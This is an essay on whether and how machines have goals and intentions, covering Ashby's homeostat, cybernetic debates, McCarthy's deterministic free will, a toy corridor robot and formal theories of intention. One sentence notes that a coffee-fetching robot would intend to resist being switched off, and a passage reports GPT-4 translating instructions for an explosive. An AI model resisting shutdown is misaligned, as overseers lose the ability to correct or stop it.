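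Ashby's homeostat consists of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current in proportion to how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet. The strengths and directions of these connections determine whether the magnets settle in the centre or swing away from it. In each unit, a switch with 25 positions sets the connections, which gives 390,625 combinations across the four units. Ashby took the connection values from a published table of random numbers. While a magnet stays near the centre, its switch does nothing. Once the magnet has turned by about 45 degrees, the switch steps through its positions until the magnet comes back.

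Ashby tested a single unit of the homeostat, connected to itself, by reversing the connection by hand. The magnet swung away, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. After another reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. Ashby also joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable when Ashby removed the fibre. An ordinary autopilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas a homeostat would do so only until its switches began to step.

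The homeostat thus has one feedback loop inside another. The inner loop moves the magnets, and the outer one replaces the inner loop's connections when they fail. The robot on the open track could have a similar outer loop if a switch moved to the next gain on a list whenever the error exceeded 8 metres. With a gain of 2.2, the errors would run 6, −7.2, 8.64, and then the switch would change the gain. If the new gain were 0.5, the next errors would be 4.32, 2.16 and 1.08.

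None of this requires indeterminism. Ashby points out that the positions of the four magnets and the four switches are enough to determine what the homeostat does next, and the random numbers were fixed once they had been wired in. The homeostat does select among mechanisms, but it has to try each setting on the real magnets, and it keeps the first one that works, even if the next one on the switch is better. Drescher's agent worked out beforehand that it would fall if it walked off the cliff. With the homeostat's method, it would have had to walk off the cliff to learn this, and it would not have survived.

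### Whose purpose?

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to most of the definitions in the 1943 paper. If behaviour is any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The paper defines a goal as a "correlation" with another object or event but leaves "correlation" undefined. In the ordinary sense, any two related things are correlated, so a stone that rolls up against a wall has reached a goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

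In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their 1950 reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. They also deny that a machine's goal is simply whatever its designer had in mind. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, cites their point that a complex weapon might turn out to pursue targets its designers never intended. To find out what a machine's goal is, one has to put it in different situations and see what it does. Rosenblueth and Wiener add that purpose comes in degrees, and they are willing to find some even in a magnetic compass or a weighted roulette wheel.

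The weapon is a good answer to the suspicion that human purposes fully explain the direction of the machine's behaviour. Whether the machine's states get their meaning from people is a separate question. The car is less convincing. A human driver would have had the same purpose if the engine had failed before the car moved, but there would have been no behaviour to analyse. Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties but thought that fundamental ones remained. He preferred to explain purpose by desire and belief, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold.

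### Goals that are missing, and goals that are too many

The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the problem of the missing goal object. If feedback means receiving signals from the goal, it is hard to see how feedback could direct a system towards something that isn't there. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that does not exist. They have a goal, but no signal from the element can be guiding them. A milder case is a missile that follows a decoy and misses its target. Its goal still seems to have been to hit the target.

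Scheffler's other problem is multiple goals. When the feedback robot comes to rest in cell 10, it has reached the beacon, the charger, the last cell and the right-hand wall. Which of them was it trying to reach? Tugby raises a similar question about a baby who cries at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone doesn't settle which. If behaviour alone gives a system its goal, then in these cases there is no fact for us to discover about which goal it had.

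One reply appeals to what the system *would* do. In Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that nobody ever opens. On this view, the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But Tugby, drawing on a criticism by the philosopher Lowell Nissen, notes that if it were freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay. Adding "as long as its goal remains the same" would make the definition circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" probably would too, since the ideal conditions are the ones in which nothing alters or thwarts the goal. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave, and suspects that the answer is the dog's goal.

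These difficulties are serious for a general definition of a goal, but most of them don't apply to the feedback robot. Its target is a fixed number, so it cannot switch to another at the door. It would follow the beacon because of a sensor, a comparison and a motor, and an engineer can describe all three without using the word "goal". Experiments also narrow down the possible targets. If somebody puts the beacon alone in cell 3, the robot goes there, so its target was not the charger, the last cell or the wall. But experiments don't narrow the possibilities down to one. If somebody taped a second beacon over the robot's sensor, the robot would stop at once, and we could say either that the second beacon had fooled it or that its target had always been a reading of zero.

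Another reply places the goal inside the system. Tugby attributes to the philosopher Frederick Adams the view that a feedback system compares its state with an inner representation of the target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, so it can have a goal that it never reaches. The usual objection is that representing something already requires intentionality, which thermostats do not seem to have. The reply also assumes that a machine's states can represent things, and whether they can is part of what we want to find out.

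### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed behaviour is both *plastic* and *persistent*. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. The system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water meets both conditions, but so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom however often and from whatever direction somebody pushes it up the side. This is a problem for Nagel's account. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers several extra conditions meant to exclude marbles and pendulums but keep the blood system, and finds fault with each.

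| Extra condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| There are at least two independent restoring forces | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other |
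| Restoring forces are independent of disturbing forces | It excludes most goal-directed systems, which work by balancing the two |
| Only the system's own structure makes the two balance | It admits the marble, since smashing the bowl also ends the balance |
| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | It admits pendulums with enough complicated attachments |

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom has no value to anyone, not because the system is too simple. If an animal had a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, or a person used them to check whether a table was steady, the same motion would serve a goal. This explains Bedau's cases well, but it seems to get some machines wrong. A torpedo that kept homing in on an abandoned hull long after the war would benefit nobody, yet it would still be steering towards the hull. And if a machine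 has no interests of its own, Bedau's proposal would make its goals depend on the people it serves.

One could also accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. Tugby thinks Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, given what they say about the compass. But their 1943 classification would have excluded the marble at the first step, because it rolls back on energy from the push and its behaviour is therefore passive. Bedau objects that if the marble counts, almost every process that settles down has a goal, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

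Requiring a *measured* gap seems a better solution. The feedback robot compares a stored target with its sensor reading, and the result drives its wheels. If an engineer changes only the stored distance, from 0 to 2, the robot stops in cell 8, so the target is one of the causes of what the robot does. No part of the marble or the bowl plays this role. The slope under the marble accounts for its motion at every moment, and the marble will come to rest somewhere else only if the bowl is tilted or reshaped. Bedau might answer that this is only another kind of complexity, but it is the kind that matters for "in order to", because it makes the target part of the explanation.

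### Success in many environments

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, and which makes the whole system around it evolve towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. A car with every turn programmed in advance can drive one known route on an empty road, much as the clock robot can cross the corridor if nobody touches it. To cope with other traffic, the car has to adjust to what its sensors detect. Flint counts thermostats among these adaptive systems. A more powerful kind simulates many possible plans, looks for one that works, and acts on it while continuing to observe the road. Flint warns against equating sophistication with this sort of search. As far as we know, a tree doesn't search through plans, but it grows less where something blocks the light, regrows lost limbs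 and shifts its roots when the water moves.

Whether this definition excludes the marble depends on how we describe the marble's target. If the target is the centre of one particular bowl, the marble succeeds in very few environments, and it fails once taken out of the bowl. But if the target is "a low point nearby", the marble succeeds on almost any uneven surface. So requiring success in a wide range of environments doesn't by itself exclude the marble. This requirement works better together with the requirement of a measured gap, which fixes the target independently of where the thing ends up. The range of environments then shows how robustly the machine pursues that target.

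By this measure the feedback robot is not very robust. With the gate at cell 7 closed, it walks to cell 6, reads a distance of 4, and tries to step right on every tick until its battery runs out. There is oil worth 6 at the other end of the corridor, but the robot doesn't register it and can't work out what would happen if it turned round. We can truly say that it stepped right in order to get closer to the beacon, but not that it stepped right *rather than* left because right led to something better.

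If somebody switches the beacon off, the robot loses even its direction. It still stores a target distance of zero, but it would store the same zero if the beacon had been on the oil can. No state inside it represents a charger in cell 10, so it cannot keep moving towards where the charger was, as a person would if the lights went out.

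## Choosing among predicted outcomes by rank

To choose right over left because of where each leads, a machine needs a prediction for each move and a way to compare the predictions. The feedback robot has neither. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, tried to describe the simplest such process in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He divided the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One works out the available actions and their consequences, and the other decides which action is preferable and does it.

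McCarthy called this free will, but said that readers who object to the name on philosophical grounds could call it imitation free will. It is less than most people mean by the term, because the agent need not know that it has choices and the theory leaves out praise and blame. The name matters little for the question of intention, because McCarthy is describing an agent that ranks the outcomes it predicts and chooses among them by rank.

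### Two formulas

McCarthy stated the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if the agent did action *a* in situation *s*. Occurs(*e*, *s*) means that event *e* actually happens in *s*. For an agent with two available actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the theory consists of two formulas:

1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*), *s*), *s*)
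2. Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = if Prefers(actor, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)) then *a*₁, else *a*₂

Formula 1 means that the actor does whatever it chooses. Formula 2 means that the actor chooses *a*₁ if it prefers the situation *a*₁ would lead to, and otherwise chooses *a*₂, including when there is a tie. McCarthy used two actions only to keep the formula short.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John". In situation S₀, John can do A₁ and end up with $2 million, or do A₂ and end up with $1 million. He prefers any situation in which he has more money. Together with the two formulas, these facts imply that John does A₁. (Strictly, the proof also needs an axiom, which McCarthy omitted, that John has no other actions available.) Dennett had argued that free will requires a complex system. McCarthy disagreed, and thought that John might be about as simple as a system with free will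 could be.

The facts about Result don't determine which action John will take. They give only the outcomes, $2 million for one action and $1 million for the other, and Formulas 1 and 2 then determine which one he takes. So a deterministic process can contain a nondeterministic theory and use it to calculate what to do. McCarthy (2006) repeats this point in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*. For example, the chooser robot works out where "left", "right" and "stay" would lead and stores the three answers. Those stored answers are the only branching involved, since each step of the program determines the next.

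List also found a fork in a deterministic system, by describing the agent in less detail. That fork disappeared when the robot ranked one option above all the others. McCarthy's fork is part of the agent's own calculation, so it exists whether or not the top options tie. McCarthy thought it also explains why people feel free, since they can notice the stage at which they have identified their options.

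### Closing the gate

Suppose all four robots start in cell 4 with the gate open. After two ticks, when they are all in cell 6, somebody closes the gate. The clock robot pushes against the gate for its remaining four steps and stops. The feedback robot keeps pushing, and so does the table robot, whose entry for cell 6 is "right". The chooser robot detects that the gate has closed and recalculates.

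| Move from cell 6 | Predicted end, gate open | Value | Predicted end, gate closed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Oil, cell 0 | 6 | Oil, cell 0 | 6 |
| Right | Charger, cell 10 | 10 | Still in cell 6 | 0 |
| Stay | Still in cell 6 | 0 | Still in cell 6 | 0 |

"Left" now ranks first, so the robot turns round and reaches the oil six ticks later.

The robot responds to its prediction, not to the gate itself. If its gate sensor had stuck on "open", it would have predicted a charge and kept pushing like the feedback robot. If the sensor had stuck on "closed" while the gate was open, the robot would have left for the oil even though it could have reached the charger.

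### Changing the ranking

If the gate stays open and an engineer swaps the two values, so that the oil is worth 10 and the charger 6, this one edit changes the chooser robot's move in every cell. Before the swap, the robot moved right in cells 0 to 9 and stayed in cell 10. Afterwards, it moves left in cells 1 to 10 and stays in cell 0. To get the same result from the table robot, the engineer would have to work out the new moves and then rewrite all 11 entries.

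The gate and the exchange show how a property of something that hasn't happened yet can explain a move. In cell 4, the robot's prediction for "right" includes a charge, its ranking puts a charge first, and it sends the winning move to its wheels. If the prediction had not included a charge, the robot would have done something else, as it did when the gate closed. The exchange showed that the move also depends on the ranking favouring a charge. "It went right because that led to a charge" is true in this sense. The charge comes too late to cause the move, but the robot predicts it while still in cell 4.

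McCarthy wrote that it is legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we are told that someone went to the kitchen to get coffee, we learn that they expected to find coffee there, that they preferred having it to the alternatives, and that they probably wouldn't have gone if they thought it had run out. Something corresponding to each of these is true of the chooser robot and the charger. But the standard is permissive. McCarthy was also willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, which on his account has only three: that the room is too cold, okay or too hot.

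### A table that makes all the same moves

An engineer could give the table robot a gate sensor and a switch with one setting for each of the two rankings. Its table would then need 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 lines, one for each combination of cell, gate and ranking. If those lines were filled in correctly, it would make the same move as the chooser robot in all 44 situations.

McCarthy discussed the same contrast in games. The usual program for tic-tac-toe considers its possible moves and what would follow from them. But the game has so few positions that a program could look up its move for each one in a table, and nobody could tell the two programs apart by playing against them. McCarthy held that only the program that considers its moves has free will in his sense, so having it depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. Real examples exist in chess, where Ken Thompson built programs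 that play endings with five or fewer pieces from tables. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that could hold a conversation.)

In the corridor, only the chooser robot has a stored answer for where "right" leads. If an engineer changes that answer from "charger" to "nothing" and leaves the sensors, the map and the ranking alone, the robot goes left. The table robot has no such answer to change, because its line for cell 4 contains "right" but not where right leads. Its ranking switch has little to do with ranking, since it just selects one set of lines or another. We could relabel the switch's positions "weekday" and "weekend" and the robot would be no harder to understand.

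In an intermediate case, an engineer could store a score for each move in each cell, such as 10 for "right" and 6 for "left" in cell 4. The robot would then rank its moves without predicting their results. McCarthy wrote a version of the theory that allows this, with preferences between actions instead of situations, but he was doubtful about it because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to. The corridor gives another reason for doubt, since the stored scores would be out of date when the gate closed and the robot would have no way to work out new ones.

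Somebody did have to compare outcomes to fill in the 44 lines. The easiest way would be to run the chooser robot in all 44 situations and copy down its moves. The table would then contain "right" for cell 4 because right led to the charger. But that explains how the line got into the table, and doesn't describe anything that happens in the table robot when it moves.

The table also grows much faster than the map. With ten gates instead of one, the table would need 22,528 lines, while the chooser robot would need only nine more gates on its map and a reading for each. Nobody could store a table for all of chess. The more situations a machine handles well, the harder it is to believe that it is looking up its moves in a table.

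Habits are a problem for any view that ties intention to comparing outcomes. McCarthy pointed out that we often practise an action in order to replace comparison with an automatic response. An experienced driver probably brakes at a red light without comparing braking with driving on, but still brakes intentionally. McCarthy answered that automatic responses do not involve his kind of free will, which is consistent but does not explain the driver's intention. It seems better to require that the agent be able to compare outcomes than that it do so every time. If the brakes failed, the driver would look for another way to stop, whereas the table robot at the closed gate cannot look for an alternative.

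### Apes and baffles

McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour involves comparing consequences, and proposed an experiment to find out whether apes can do it. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With only one baffle, though, the ape might just learn which way to push the lever for each position of the baffle, and would then work like the table robot.

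The improved version has six baffles with two positions each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 settings. The experimenter sets the baffles at random before each trial. The ape practises on 32 of the settings and then faces the other 32. McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape can follow the prize from baffle to baffle in its mind if it succeeds on the new settings without further trial and error.

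The design works because a table learned from 32 settings has no entries for the remaining 32. An ape relying on such a table would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 32 times in a row is about one in four billion. A perfect score would therefore rule out pure memory, but it could still come from a short rule that happened to give the right answer for every setting, so the experimenter would have to choose an arrangement of baffles that had no such rule.

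McCarthy hoped somebody would try this. The experiment in *Hardly habitual* is similar in that chimpanzees and gorillas could see how the apparatus worked. Paper straws threaded through a transparent tube kept a piece of food from falling, and the apes had to pull out the straws below it. Straws above the food made no difference. The researchers varied the number of straws in both positions and found that the apes responded flexibly. But the apes didn't have to choose between two actions by predicting the result of each.

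McCarthy suggested looking for evidence inside the frog's brain. Suppose that one area responds differently to the taste of different flies, and becomes weakly active when the frog merely sees a fly. If a frog that saw two flies activated the two taste patterns in turn, and then consistently caught the fly with one kind of taste, McCarthy would have given up his "prejudice" that frogs do not compare consequences. This would be better evidence than the lever could provide, because it would identify the predictions themselves.

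### Which outcome was the reason?

When the robot goes right, it gets a charge and ends up against the right-hand wall. Suppose its motor also gets warm, because six steps heat the motor and four do not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for which of these outcomes the robot intended, in the sense of the intention *with which* someone acts. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

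In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. So he intended to collect the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

We have to treat the robot's charge and oil as separate benefits whose values add up, since the test includes a case in which it gets both. Going right is worth 10. If the robot were sure of a charge whichever way it went, going left would be worth 10 + 6 = 16 and it would go left, so the charge was its reason for going right. If instead it were sure of a warm motor, going left would still be worth only 6 and it would still go right, so the warm motor was a side effect.

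The exact definition uses a causal model, which consists of variables for the agent's decision, for what the decision affects, and for *utility*, the score the agent tries to maximise. The model represents the world as the agent takes it to be. A *policy* is a rule for making the decision, and a *setting* is one way that the things outside the model's control might turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes *O* in setting *e* if it meets three conditions:

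1. *O* is part of a set of outcomes *Y* (possibly *O* itself), each paired with a set of settings, and *e* is among the settings paired with every outcome in *O*.
2. The agent could have followed another policy, π̂, such that the expected utility of π is no greater than the expected utility of π̂ when every outcome in *Y* is held, in its paired settings, at the value that π would have given it.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies condition 2.

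The formal conditions give the same result as the informal argument. Let π be going right and π̂ going left, with the open gate as the only setting. For the charge, condition 2 requires 10 ≤ 16, which is true. The only smaller set is the empty one, which guarantees nothing and would require 10 ≤ 6, so condition 3 also holds. For the warm motor, condition 2 requires 10 ≤ 6, which is false. The charge and warm motor together would satisfy condition 2, but the charge does so alone, so condition 3 excludes the pair. Using "stay" as the alternative gives the same answers, since 10 ≤ 10 is true for the charge and 10 ≤ 0 is false for the warm motor.

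Condition 1 allows for sets because a person may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she could get only one of these. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. Donating is then worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not donate. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation.

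Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model contains a causal path from the decision, through the outcome, to utility. This helps with Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. The robot doesn't intend to touch the wall, because touching it doesn't affect the robot's score. Passing the gate does affect the score, since the robot can't get a charge without it, and the definition counts it as an intended means. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and, a less welcome result, to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

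An agent acts on its own model of the world, so its false beliefs matter to what it intends. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle in this way. By contrast, a robot whose gate sensor is stuck on "open" pushes at a closed gate and fails to get the charge it intended to get. Its reason for pushing is still that, in its model, pushing leads to a charge.

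The definition assumes that the agent has a model and a utility, so it can identify which outcome an agent intended, but not whether a machine can have intentions at all. It doesn't apply to the table robot, which has no model. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes the system's behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does what is best under any change to its environment and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility. They acknowledge that the behavioural version may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems. The feedback robot meets this version's condition, because it stops when somebody puts the beacon next to it. A table robot with extra lines for "already charged" would meet it too.

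When Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's GPT-4, one result was hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. An engineer can avoid this problem with the chooser robot by adding a charge to the stored result for "left" and changing nothing else.

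### "It is only another mechanism"

Someone might object that the ranking adds nothing important. The feedback robot has a circuit that subtracts one number from another, and the chooser robot has a circuit that finds the largest of three numbers. Both seem to be only machinery.

The chooser robot is only machinery, as Drescher's agent was, but machines can differ in ways that matter to whether they do something "in order to" get a result. A coin sorter ranks coins that are already in front of it, whereas the chooser robot ranks the results of its own possible moves and then produces the one it ranked highest. Its choice also depends on a result it never obtains. In cell 4 it heads for the charger, but it would turn round if somebody raised the value of the oil from 6 to 11. No change to the oil would affect the feedback robot.

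*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* contains a stronger form of the objection, which contrasts deliberation with calculation. A judge who must follow a rule that takes 25% off a sentence for three mitigating factors and 30% for four is only calculating, and the lawmaker did the real deliberating. The paper treats maximising utility in the same way. Once somebody has assigned values to the options and set the rule "take the highest", the deliberation is over and the behaviour has been "pre-decided". Real deliberation occurs when an organism's inherited goals conflict and do not settle what to do, as when a lion approaches a grazing gazelle that needs both food and safety. The objection does not depend on determinism, which the paper regards as compatible with agency.

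The chooser robot does not deliberate in this sense, because it never considers whether a charge *should* count for more than oil. It is less clear that its designers decided its moves in advance. They fixed the values 10, 6 and 0, but they need not have known that anyone would close the gate while the robot was in cell 6. The judge is more like the table robot, because the judge's rule goes straight from the facts of the case to a sentence, without any prediction of what a longer or shorter sentence would lead to. The gazelle does not seem to have a stronger claim to choosing than the chooser robot does. According to the paper, the outcome depends on which of the gazelle's inherited mechanisms the situation activates most strongly, which is also a comparison of magnitudes and need not involve prediction. The robot's values did come from other people, but that raises the question of whose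 ends it serves, which would arise even if nobody doubted that the robot chooses.

### Outcomes that never happen

The other objection is that the robot has nothing real to choose between. It goes right, so the trip to the oil exists only in its model.

McCarthy accepted part of this. He wrote that the results an agent compares are approximate situations in a theory it uses to make decisions, not complete states of the world. He considered working out what kind of thing these results should be one of the problems of building human-level AI. But the objection applies equally to the outcome the robot chooses, since the robot has not reached the charger while it is in cell 4. At that point, both outcomes exist only as predictions, and both predictions are real states of the machine that affect what it does.

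The prediction about the oil is true if the robot *can* reach it, and McCarthy (2000) defined "can" for deterministic machines. Part of a system can produce a result if some sequence of signals, substituted for that part's own outputs, would produce it. In McCarthy's example, unit 1 sends the number 2 to unit 2, which adds it to its total and goes from 0 to 2. Totals never fall, so unit 2 will never be at 1. But it would have been at 1 if unit 1 had sent a 1, so unit 1 can put unit 2 in that state, even though it won't.

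By this definition, the chooser robot can reach the oil from cell 4, since four "left" signals to its wheels would take it there. The clock robot can reach it too, because what a part can do depends on how it connects to its surroundings, not on its inner workings. The chooser robot therefore has no more options than the clock robot. Unlike the clock robot, it makes predictions about its options and acts on those predictions.

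The answer also depends on where we disconnect the system. If we cut a person off at the joints and move the joints ourselves, the person "can" jump over a building. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the muscles' limits rule out the jump, but someone who never learned to ride a unicycle still can ride one. If we cut where decisions reach the rest of the brain, the person's knowledge also counts, so nobody can dial a secret telephone number they don't know. One could keep narrowing the definition until people can do only what they actually do, but McCarthy thought "can" would then be superfluous. He saw no need to look for a single best definition, because people use several, sometimes in the same sentence. For the chooser robot, the useful place to cut is between the comparison and the wheels, because this excludes the ranking that determines what the robot will do but keeps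 the corridor and gate that determine what it would get.

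## Keeping to a choice once it is made

The chooser robot repeats its whole comparison on every tick and keeps no record of its earlier choices. This works well while the values stay fixed. Suppose that the charger is worth 10 and the oil 9 on even ticks, and the other way round on odd ticks. The robot starts in cell 4 on tick 0, when the charger ranks first, so it steps right to cell 5. On tick 1 the oil ranks first, so it steps back to cell 4. It shuttles between the two cells forever and gets nothing, although either end of the corridor is always worth at least 9.

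An engineer can fix this by adding one register, a small piece of memory that stores the robot's current choice. The robot keeps that choice unless another option is better by more than 3.

| Tick | Charger | Oil | Robot that decides afresh | Robot with the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 to 4 | 7 to 8 |
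| 4 | 10 | 9 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 to 4 | 9 to 10 |

The second robot reaches the charger in six ticks. It is still deterministic, because the register is part of its state. On every odd tick it ranks the oil first but steps towards the charger anyway, so its preference at that moment differs from the goal it is set on. This could not happen in the original robot.

The shuttling robot also keeps making false predictions. In cell 4 it predicts that going right will lead to the charger, but that is true only if it keeps going right, and it turns back one tick later. A robot that keeps to its choices makes such predictions come true.

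A robot that knew how the values would change would not need the register. It would calculate on tick 0, in cell 4, that it could reach the charger on tick 6, when it is worth 10, or the oil on tick 4, when it is worth 9. It would get the same ranking on every later tick, so it would never turn back. Commitment is therefore useful mainly to agents that cannot foresee or calculate everything.

### Plans that settle a question

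The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this point. According to his summary in *Rational Planning Agency*, plans settle practical questions about the future, then pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions, and guide action. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents.

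Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing whether to go. They work out how to get there, ignore options that would make them miss it, and plan the rest of the day around being there. Merely wanting to attend has none of these effects. A person can want to be at the meeting and also want to be at the beach at the same hour, but cannot sensibly intend both.

Plans are usually incomplete. An agent may decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or whether to pay by card. How much a plan specifies affects which other plans are compatible with it. Spending all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open.

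In the 1988 design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, so the agent doesn't spend time on them. A second mechanism, the *filter override*, lets through those that look important enough. The agent then weighs the option against the existing plan and may still keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues use a repair robot called Rosie to illustrate why the override is hard to set. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a video display. If it finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down, it should drop its plan and turn the contrast up. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, a long comparison might show that repair is slightly better than replacement, but could take more time than it saves. And if the room contains a different spare tube, Rosie may do best to ignore it, even if it is slightly better than the one Rosie brought.

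No override that reopens settled choices could get every case right. To reopen a choice only when changing it would be worthwhile, the override would already have to determine that the change was worthwhile, and the agent could then switch without deliberating.

### When to give up a choice

The corridor robot's "more than 3" rule has a precedent in a simulation from around 1990. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how Pollack and Ringuette put an agent on a grid called Tileworld, where it earned points by pushing tiles into holes. While it was heading for one hole, others could appear. The agent reconsidered only if

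points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*

where *v* is a fixed number. The corridor robot uses the same rule with *v* = 3. In a variant of Tileworld, Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered on every tick, after several ticks, or only after finishing what they had started. The agents that never reconsidered early did best when the world changed slowly, and those that always reconsidered did best when it changed very fast.

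Cariani has two objections to extending the rule from points to everything an agent might want. The first is that the size of a difference in desirability means nothing until someone fixes a scale. If an engineer multiplied all the corridor robot's values by ten, the charger and oil would be worth 100 and 90, the gap would exceed 3, and the robot would shuttle again. The engineer could easily fix this by adjusting the threshold to the scale. The second, more serious objection is that working out how desirable each option is takes about as much effort as deliberating, so the rule saves none. This is true of the corridor robot, which still traces every course to its end on each tick. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a rival does well enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort.

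The rule also needs an exception for choices the agent can no longer carry out. Suppose the oil is worth only 2 and the gate closes when the robot is in cell 6. Going right would then gain the robot nothing, but the oil is better by only 2, so the robot keeps pushing at the gate.

The formal theory in Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), deals with such cases directly. Cohen and Levesque analyse commitment by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if:

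1. it believes that *p* is not yet true;
2. it has chosen that *p* be true later;
3. it will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, by Rao and Georgeff, calls an agent *fanatically* committed if it has only these grounds for dropping a goal. An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds.

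If the gate is closed but the robot's program allows for it opening again, a fanatical robot will never believe that charging is impossible, so it will wait in cell 6 until its battery runs out. A relativized robot could also give up once the gate has been closed for ten ticks. Both depend on their beliefs, so neither would give up if its gate sensor had stuck on "open".

### Intentions as patterns of activity

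A state that lasts until its job is done can also be built without a register. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, model intentions as patterns of activity in simulated populations of neurons. Their robot, a vehicle with an arm, moves around a virtual world of paint buckets and blocks. It learns which colour results from putting one paint on another, and uses this knowledge to paint blocks in the colours it "desires".

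Each population forms a *field*, whose points stand for values of something such as colour or location. The activation *u* at a point changes according to

τ × (rate of change of *u*) = −*u* + *h* + input + interaction

In this deterministic equation, τ sets how slowly the activation changes, and *h* is a negative resting level. Nearby active points raise the interaction term, and more distant ones lower it. With weak input, activation settles below a threshold and has little effect on anything else. Stronger input pushes it over the threshold, and neighbouring points then excite one another and form a peak. The peak resists distracting inputs, and with suitable settings it remains after the input that caused it has gone.

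Suppose the robot intends to drive to a bucket. A node for driving switches on, and a peak in a connected field represents the target location. Another field compares this target with the robot's estimate of its own position. When the two match, a peak forms in this second field and activates a *condition-of-satisfaction* node, which switches the driving node off. Tekülve and Schöner take the term from Searle, who uses it for what has to happen for an intention to succeed. In their model, the condition of satisfaction is also a physical event that ends the intention.

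The robot needs a separate mechanism for failure. Before driving, it tries to recall where it has seen an object of the right colour. If it finds no match, a *condition-of-dissatisfaction* node ends the attempt and the robot starts exploring. Stopping on success and stopping on failure resemble Cohen and Levesque's two grounds for dropping a goal.

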